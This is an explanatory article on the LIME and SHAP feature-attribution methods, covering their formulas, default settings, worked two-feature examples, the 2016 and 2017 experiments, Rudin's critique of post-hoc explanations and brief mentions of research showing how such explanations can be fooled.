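# LIME and SHAP: how local surrogate explanations work, where they fail and how they can be manipulated

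## Explaining one decision with a simpler model

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) a year later. Both methods run a model on altered copies of one input and summarize the results as a short list of numbers, one for each feature of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues noted in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that people have applied them in law, medicine, finance and science.

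In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a credit model on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The model gave one applicant a 70% chance of being a bad credit risk, above the 25% cut-off, so the loan was refused. The applicant wanted 48 months to repay, while approved applicants averaged around 18, and had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and nobody could look through all those trees and see why this applicant came out at 70%.

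A feature attribution for this refusal lists a number for each feature's contribution to this one prediction. A feature is one item of information the model uses, such as the loan term or the checking balance. The sign of the number gives the direction (here, plus means towards refusal) and the size gives the strength. The loan term had the largest number and the checking balance the second largest, and both counted against the applicant. Credit history counted in the applicant's favour, which is a bit odd because the code in the record was "critical/other credits". An entry of +0.135, a value mentioned by Van den Bulck and colleagues, would mean that the feature raised the predicted risk by 13.5 percentage points, measured from the model's average prediction. The model had 17 features, so the full list has 17 numbers, but the applicant would normally see only the top few.

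The forest is a black box, a model whose outputs people can query but whose workings they can't read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because it is a trade secret, and that either can be true without the other. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be readable if the company published it.

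Secrecy matters most to an auditor, meaning an outside party who checks a model, usually only by querying it. An auditor could be a regulator, a journalist or a firm that the company hires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also uses "auditor" for in-house staff, but they can generally ask to see the code.

An attribution for one applicant is a local explanation, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. Neither can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that is very important overall may not matter in a particular case, or vice versa. Loan term could cause this application to be rejected but have almost no effect on an application for a one-year loan. To show how the model behaves overall, Ribeiro and colleagues pick a small, varied set of cases and have a person read the explanations.

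LIME and SHAP explanations are also post-hoc, because a separate procedure explains the model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model that a person can read. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested again within two years. Its full set of rules predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still treats the split between readable models and black boxes with explanations added later as the field's main division.

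### The common recipe

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. To build one, the method makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, called perturbations. One copy might have a shorter loan term, and another a different balance and credit history. The method runs the black box on every copy, records the predicted risk, and assigns each prediction a weight for how much it should count. It then fits the simple model to the weighted predictions and reports its coefficients. This model usually just adds up a contribution from each feature, and there is no reason to expect it to work away from the original input.

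Slack and colleagues write LIME and SHAP as two versions of the same minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2 \; + \; \Omega(g)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the input that needs explaining, here the applicant's record.
- $z$ is one perturbation of $x$, and $Z$ is the set of all the perturbations.
- $f$ is the black box, so $f(z)$ is its output for the altered record.
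- $g$ is a candidate surrogate, and $G$ is the family of models from which it must come, usually linear ones.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the perturbation $z$.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance the number of non-zero coefficients in $g$.
- $\xi(x)$ is the winner, the surrogate with the smallest total.

Suppose the black box returns 0.70 for an altered record and the surrogate returns 0.60. The squared difference is 0.01. If the record has a weight of 1, it adds 0.01 to the total. If it has a weight of 0.1, it adds only 0.001, and the surrogate would have to miss by about 0.32 to add as much as a miss of 0.10 adds at full weight. The surrogate therefore has to be most accurate on the records with the highest weights. The penalty limits the surrogate's complexity, because a surrogate with hundreds of non-zero coefficients might fit very well but be impossible for anyone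 to understand.

LIME and SHAP differ mainly in how they fill in $\pi_x$ and $\Omega$. LIME uses rules of thumb, with more weight on perturbations closer to the original, while SHAP derives its choices from game theory. (The loan attribution above came from TreeSHAP, a variant that computes SHAP values directly from the structure of the trees and skips the fitting. It therefore needs the trees themselves, where the general recipe needs only the model's answers.)

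The formula doesn't specify which perturbations to make or what to substitute for a feature's real value, so two analysts could each solve the problem correctly and give the same applicant different reasons. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed this family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of assumptions.

### What people use the explanations for

Debugging has the most direct evidence behind it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad image classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal on a snowy background a wolf. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten students said they trusted it. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's highlighting of the regions behind each prediction, only three trusted it,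 and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same people answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also easy to spot once highlighted.

The text example is closer to what happens in practice, because nobody planted the fault. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94% on held-out posts, so its accuracy did not reveal a problem. But the explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about religion from other sources, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance.

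*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users.

The second use is justifying a decision to the person it affects. A US lender that turns down an applicant must by law state its principal reasons. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires in its official commentary (*Interp 9*) that those reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and adds that more than four are unlikely to help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for producing notices that state these reasons. It groups related features into factors, uses a method related to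 SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile among those factors, and names the ones with the biggest shares. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty still stands.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act similarly gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and credit scoring counts as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice also considered a case in which an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

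Financial institutions commonly use SHAP and LIME to explain opaque models, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) objects that an attribution explains a refusal without telling the applicant which changes would be enough to reverse it. Van den Bulck and colleagues add that an ordinary applicant can't be expected to know what a value like +0.135 means.

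Slack and colleagues count detecting discrimination among the primary uses of such explanations. An auditor who finds race or sex near the top of an attribution has reason to investigate. It's much riskier to clear a model because race is missing from the list.

LIME and SHAP are attractive for all of these jobs because, in their general form, they need only query access and work on any model, including future ones. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for this approach with the example of deciding whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. The vocabulary is so large, and words like "not" interact with their neighbours so much, that no short list of rules will be accurate. The paper therefore favours letting the model be as complicated as the task requires and explaining its predictions separately.

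### Rudin's objection

Rudin thinks that people making high-stakes decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan or goes to prison, should use a model they can understand instead of explaining an opaque one with a simpler model.

Part of the argument is that every explanation of a true black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. This argument is slightly weaker against LIME and SHAP, because a local surrogate only has to match the model near one input. It could do that very well even if it matched poorly elsewhere, but someone has to check that it does.

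A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but its explanation ("because they are black") would be false because the model doesn't use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

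Rudin also argues that black boxes add little accuracy. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results and fix the data helped far more. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model above is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task.

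This argument is strong for credit and criminal justice, where the data come in tables. It is weaker for text and images, although Rudin thinks designers can make image models somewhat easier to interpret without losing accuracy.

The best reply is that outsiders often have only query access. Rudin's mandate is aimed at people who build and sell models. A journalist investigating a secret score already in use can't replace it with three rules, and can at most send it inputs and study the outputs. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least query access. It doesn't expose trade secrets, the same test still works after the company retrains the model, and an auditor can try hypothetical cases before anyone deploys it. Rudin largely concedes the practical point, and describes the profit in proprietary models as an obstacle that only policy could remove.

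Still, the reply has limits. Cen and Alur concede that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The reply also doesn't apply to a bank that runs SHAP on its own model, since the bank has full access and might have built a readable model instead. The argument continues. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports deep pessimism about such explanations, in medicine and beyond, but defends them.

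### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute gets easier to follow once one separates three questions that people tend to run together.

Anyone who can query both the surrogate and the model can measure how well they match. For the refused applicant, this means checking whether the simple sum gives roughly the same risk as the forest for records close to the applicant's own.

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so a second run might rank the checking balance above the loan term when the first run ranked it below. A procedure can also return the same list every time and still be wrong about the model.

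Can an interested party control the explanation? The lender usually chooses the model, the explanation method and the settings, and wants to avoid losing a discrimination case. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such a provider has many ways to steer a local explanation without anyone noticing. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race alone, yet LIME and SHAP both produced innocent-looking explanations for them. Checking the other two questions wouldn't have exposed these classifiers, because a surrogate can closely match such a classifier on the perturbations, run after run, while the classifier applies a different rule to real people.

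## How LIME fits a linear model around one input

LIME follows the common procedure, perturbing the input by splitting it into parts and removing some of them at random. The public implementation also does this, but it differs from the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues in several details that change the numerical results.

### Parts that can be present or absent

Ribeiro and colleagues call the list of parts the interpretable representation. It has a one for each part that is present and a zero for each part that is missing, so the original input is all ones. The surrogate uses only this list, while the black box receives a full input that LIME rebuilds from it. The explanation can therefore be about words even when a text classifier turns them into long vectors that readers can't interpret.

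For text, the parts are the different words. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a spam filter and the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Removing "Christmas", "my" and "channel!" gives the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. In the five altered comments that Molnar prints, the predicted chance of spam is 0.99 if "channel!" remains and 0.17 if it doesn't, whichever other words are missing. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient.

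For images, the parts are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, because changing one pixel would rarely affect a prediction. By default, LIME removes a patch by filling it with its average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). A patch that was already nearly uniform hardly changes, so it can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it. In a case study on plants, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that other ways of dividing the image into patches suited LIME better than the default.

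The original LIME proposal covered text and images, and the public implementation later added a version for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes this version. The tabular version divides each numeric column into four bins with equal shares of the training records. A part counts as present if the perturbed value falls in the same bin as the original. Suppose that a quarter of past loans ran for more than 24 months. The refused applicant wanted 48 months, so the part would be "term over 24 months". A perturbation with a 30-month term gets a one, and a perturbation with a 23-month term gets a zero.

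The coefficients depend only on which bins the input falls in. An applicant who wanted a 25-month loan and fell in the same bins as the first applicant on every other feature would get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This would happen even though the forest might predict quite different risks for the two applicants.

The presence or absence of parts of an input can't explain everything a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where no set of image patches accounts for the label.

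### Making the perturbations and weighting them

In the paper, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. The image implementation flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep each patch, so about half of the picture usually disappears. For tables, LIME picks a bin at random for each column and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. This ignores correlations between columns, so some of the resulting records are off-data inputs, meaning combinations of values that real data would rarely or never contain, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

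The paper's formula for the weight of a perturbation is an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. LIME's code for tabular data, *lime tabular*, takes the square root of this expression. This halves the exponent, so the same width gives a somewhat wider neighbourhood than in the paper.

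For tabular data, the distance is the square root of the number of columns that landed in a different bin. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 3.09 for the credit model's 17 features. A perturbation with one changed column has a weight of 0.95. If all 17 columns change, the weight is still 0.41. This minimum is the same for a table of any size because the width is proportional to the largest possible distance. With four equal bins, a typical perturbation has three quarters of its columns changed and a weight of about 0.51.

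So the default for tables isn't very local. LIME also draws the values from the whole range of the training data. Molnar considers this problematic, but adds that it makes it more likely that some predictions will differ from the original one, so the linear model has something to fit. The code has an option to sample around the input instead, but it has no effect while binning is on, which is the default.

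### Selecting features and fitting the model

The surrogate is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros:

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + w_2 z'_2 + \dots$$

In this formula, $z'$ is the list for one perturbation, $w_0$ is the intercept and the other $w$'s are the coefficients. LIME chooses the intercept and coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error, with at most $K$ features having a non-zero coefficient. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME first runs Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and loosens the penalty until $K$ features have non-zero coefficients. It then refits the model on those $K$ features by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

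The implementation uses Lasso to select features only if the user asks for it. By default, it adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. For more than six, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. The final fit is ridge regression with a mild penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with the default 5,000 perturbations and a reasonable width, the result is practically the same as with no penalty.

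LIME shows the user the coefficients in order of absolute size. For a table, each comes with its bin, for example "term over 24 months: +0.12". This coefficient estimates how much the predicted risk rises when the term is in that bin rather than outside it. It isn't a slope, so it doesn't measure the effect of one month more or less. The implementation also returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R², which measures how well the surrogate fits the weighted perturbations. The surrogate's prediction often differs from the black box's because the original is only one of the thousands of records in the fit, and the fit doesn't require the two predictions to match.

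Running the black box takes most of LIME's computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction by Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

### The default settings

The LIME documentation lists the following defaults. The widths in different columns aren't comparable, because the distances are on different scales.

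| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √columns | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features in the fit | 10 | 10 | all patches |
| Features shown | 10 | 10 | 5 |

LIME uses bins because they make the output easier to read, and according to the documentation, adding features one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many. But neither the paper nor the documentation includes a reason for switching methods at six features, using four bins, or choosing any of the three widths. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant $K$ and left other values, and the question of how many perturbations are enough, to future work.

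The most serious gap is in how the kernel width is chosen. Molnar questions where the 0.75 comes from and says nobody has a good way to find the best width. DIANNA, another package that wraps the same explainer, sets a default width of 25 for tables in its *Source code for lime_tabular*. At that width, a 17-column record with every column changed would keep almost 99% of the full weight. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that a badly chosen width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

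### An example with two features

Suppose a model has two features, each of which LIME can keep or remove, and every perturbation counts equally in the fit. There are four possible perturbations, counting the original.

| Features kept | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.9 | 0.775 | +0.125 |
| first only | 0.2 | 0.325 | −0.125 |
| second only | 0.3 | 0.425 | −0.125 |
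| neither | 0.1 | −0.025 | +0.125 |

With equal weights, a feature's coefficient is the average output when LIME keeps the feature minus the average output when LIME removes it. For the first feature this is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, and for the second it is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. The intercept is −0.025, so the surrogate predicts −0.025 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.775 for the original input, while the model outputs 0.9.

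The gap exists because the two features interact. Keeping the first feature raises the output by 0.1 if the second is missing (from 0.1 to 0.2) and by 0.6 if the second is present (from 0.3 to 0.9). An additive model has to give the first feature the same effect in both cases, and the fitted effect is 0.35, the average of the two. More perturbations wouldn't close the gap, because the fit already includes every possible one.

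The size of the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Doing the same sum with the outputs of any additive surrogate gives

$$(w_0 + w_1 + w_2) - (w_0 + w_1) - (w_0 + w_2) + w_0 = 0$$

whatever the coefficients are. The surrogate's four errors must therefore absorb the whole 0.5 between them, and an equally weighted fit splits it into four errors of 0.125. Other weights only move the error around. The default kernel for tables would give the four records weights of 1, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.41, which changes the coefficients to about 0.40 and 0.50 and the prediction to 0.82.

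The gap can get much bigger when the output depends on more parts jointly. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is complete and 0 if any piece is missing. If the shape is spread over $p$ patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With five patches that is about 0.06 each, and a surrogate fitted with equal weight on every sample predicts 0.19 for the intact image, where the detector outputs 1. The explanation still identifies the right patches, because all the others get roughly zero, even though the surrogate's prediction is far off.

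### Choosing which cases to read

SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick") is Ribeiro and colleagues' method for picking a small, varied set of cases. It explains many inputs and scores each feature by the square root of its summed absolute coefficients across them. It then picks cases one by one, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance from features not yet covered. The chosen set always covers at least 63% as much importance as the best possible set of the same size. By default, the implementation picks five cases from a random sample of 1,000. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

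### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models for which they knew the correct explanation. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Garreau and von Luxburg's theory for tabular data partly supports this result. If the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model doesn't use get zero apart from noise. But they found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from trees, which is relevant to the credit model.

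The researchers next tested whether people could use the explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. They trained the other on the same data after removing many of the words that wouldn't carry over to other texts. This second classifier scored lower on held-out newsgroup posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone who relied on the held-out score would have chosen the worse classifier.

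The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and weren't machine-learning experts. Each saw six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. Each of the four combinations was tested with 100 participants, who were good at finding the better classifier in all four. LIME did better than the greedy method with both ways of choosing documents, and submodular pick helped a lot. Since the greedy method also worked, much of the benefit probably came from seeing influential words, whichever method found them.

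In another experiment, people repaired the worse classifier. Ten Mechanical Turk workers each read ten explanations, each with ten words, and marked words to delete, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five people then did the same for each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. None of the workers saw the religion web pages used for testing or knew about them, but accuracy on those pages rose. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so all three took just under 11. Submodular pick again worked better than choosing documents at random. Its users removed about 200 words for each final classifier, compared with 157 for users shown random documents. Every group used LIME explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with a plain list of the classifier's most influential words.

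In the wolf and husky test, the classifier relied on the background. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The students saw two mistakes: a wolf without snow classified as a husky, and a husky with snow classified as a wolf. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow.

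The wolf classifier was deliberately bad, but it applied the same rule to LIME's perturbations as to real photographs. When LIME masked the snow, the output changed just as it would have for a picture taken on grass. The newsgroup classifiers also treated perturbed and real inputs alike. These experiments are good evidence that LIME can expose a careless mistake, at least when the mistake is easy to recognise once pointed out. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test a classifier built to hide its reliance on snow.

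## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

Like LIME, SHAP runs the black box on records with some features removed. It uses the results to divide the gap between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction among the features. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the features are the players and the gap is the winnings.

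### The Shapley value

Suppose the features join the model one at a time. The change in the output when a feature joins is that feature's marginal contribution, which can depend on which features joined earlier. The feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

The two-feature model from the LIME example outputs 0.9 with both features, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.1 with neither. The features can be added in two orders.

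| Order | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first, then second | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| second, then first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The attributions are 0.35 and 0.45. Adding them to the base value of 0.1, the output with neither feature, gives exactly 0.9.

For $M$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

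Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any set of features without $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features, a feature's contribution has weight 1/3 when it is added first, 1/3 when it is added last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can be added second.

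### The axioms

Shapley's argument for this average was that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the base value. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always contribute the same amount get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
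- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The two-feature model shows roughly how the proof works. Its gap of 0.8 consists of 0.1 that the first feature adds alone, 0.2 that the second adds alone, and 0.5 that appears only when both are present. The dummy property gives the first feature all of the 0.1 and the second all of the 0.2. Symmetry and completeness give each feature half of the 0.5. Additivity means each feature's shares can be summed, giving 0.35 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Any game breaks down into pieces like these, so the four properties determine how to divide the total in every game.

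Additivity is the least obvious of the four. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, a rule could split the gap equally among every feature that has any effect, which here would mean 0.4 each. Additivity makes sense for a random forest, since the forest's output is an average over its trees. It also ensures that a linear model's attributions reflect the size of its coefficients, as Kumar and colleagues accept. They find the results much less informative when features multiply. If a model's output is the product of independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

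Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a slightly different list. They kept completeness, under the name "local accuracy", and required that features missing from the input get an attribution of zero. Their third property, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that symmetry was redundant.

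Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) disprove that last claim with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model multiplies three features, which all equal 1 in the input being explained and are almost always 0 in the data. A rule that adds the features in a fixed order gives nearly all the credit to the last one. This rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but Shapley values would give each feature a third of the credit. Putting symmetry back on the list of properties fixes the claim, so the mistake doesn't undermine SHAP itself.

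### Where LIME and SHAP put the error

LIME's equally weighted fit to this model produced the same two coefficients, but its surrogate predicted 0.775 for the original input instead of 0.9. SHAP fixes the intercept at 0.1, and its surrogate predicts exactly 0.9 for that input.

The interaction still causes errors in SHAP's surrogate, which is exact only when both features are present or both are absent. It predicts 0.45 with only the first feature, where the model outputs 0.2, and 0.55 with only the second, where the model outputs 0.3. LIME spread the error over all four records, while SHAP confines it to these two, which the user never sees. Completeness therefore guarantees an exact total, but not that each share means what a reader takes it to mean.

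With more features, LIME's coefficients usually differ from the Shapley values too. For the detector that responded only to a complete shape spread over five patches, LIME gave each patch a coefficient of about 0.06. If the detector outputs 0 for an image with every patch removed, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the five values add up to the detector's output of 1.

SHAP and LIME also compare a prediction with different averages. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. SHAP explains why a driver's predicted risk differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains why it differs from the average for similar drivers. In practice, the difference is smaller for tabular data because LIME's default neighbourhood covers most of the training data.

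### KernelSHAP

The exact formula requires $v(S)$ for every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The credit model has 17 features, which form 131,072 subsets. Each $v(S)$ is usually an average over many reference records, so with 100 records, explaining the prediction for one applicant would take about 13 million runs of the model.

Lundberg and Lee found a way to get the same numbers from LIME's regression. It returns Shapley values exactly if it has no complexity penalty, covers every subset, and weights each perturbation by

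$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. They called the method Kernel SHAP.

SHAP's kernel gives the most weight to perturbations with almost all or almost none of the features present, and the least to those with about half present. LIME's kernel, by contrast, simply falls as more features change. With 17 features, a perturbation with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent has a SHAP weight of about 0.059. A perturbation with eight features present has a weight of about 0.000009, which is 6,435 times smaller.

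The reason is that SHAP averages over the orders in which features can join, and a feature is as likely to join first as ninth. Only the empty set can come before a feature that joins first, but any of 12,870 sets of eight could come before one that joins ninth, so each of those sets gets very little weight.

When all the features are present, or none are, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. Those two records therefore become constraints that the fit must satisfy exactly:

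$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = f(x)$$

The second constraint is completeness. Software can build both into the calculation, or approximate them with a huge weight such as a million.

In the two-feature model, the constraints fix the intercept at 0.1 and the sum of the attributions at 0.8. The other two records have equal weights, and on their own they would give attributions of 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.3. Least squares splits the remaining 0.5 equally between the two attributions, which gives 0.35 and 0.45 again.

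Evaluating every subset would save no computation, so KernelSHAP takes a sample, with higher-weighted subsets more likely to be chosen. The individual attributions are therefore estimates. The constraint makes them add up exactly even if the sample is far too small, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of its 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of sampling Shapley values to reach similar accuracy, and LIME's values could differ considerably from those of either method. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) reduces the work further by assuming that features interact only in small groups. If they interact only in pairs, a 17-feature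 model needs about 153 parameters instead of 131,072. However, the result may stay inexact even if the method evaluates every subset of features.

Lundberg and Lee also asked Mechanical Turk workers to explain two simple models. In the first, a sickness score was 2 for a patient with both fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for anyone else. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second. In the second model, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5 for the best score. Fifty-two people divided the money among the men, whose Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

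The workers' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. But the workers could see the whole model, and their task was to divide a total among contributors, which is the problem Shapley's rule was designed for. The study is therefore evidence that the rule matches people's idea of fair shares, but not that SHAP helps anyone understand a model with 17 features.

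### TreeSHAP

For models built from decision trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling. It follows all subsets of features down each tree at once and tracks how much each leaf contributes to them. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each and depth $D$. The time therefore grows with the size of the trees and doesn't double with every extra feature.

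TreeSHAP is exact only in that it computes the full sum over subsets. It still needs a definition of $v(S)$, and its two versions use different ones.

### What "absent" means

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, fills in the rest from the reference data and averages the model's outputs. The attributions depend on both the choice of reference data and how SHAP draws values from them.

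The marginal version draws the replacement values without regard to the features it keeps:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version draws values that are consistent with the features it keeps:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In these formulas, $x_S$ is the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ is randomly drawn values for the other features. If the applicant is 19 and SHAP treats employment history as absent, the marginal version may fill in 30 years of employment from another person's record. The conditional version uses only employment histories that 19-year-olds have.

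The two versions agree if the features are independent, but can differ a lot otherwise. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1. Both features are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and both are 1 in the input being explained.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v$ with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
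| $v$ with feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to feature 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to feature 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The two versions differ only in the third row of values. If only feature 2 is present, the marginal version draws feature 1 at random, so the average output stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, feature 1 must also be 1, so feature 2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, for an average of 0.25. Both versions are complete, because each one's attributions add up to 0.5.

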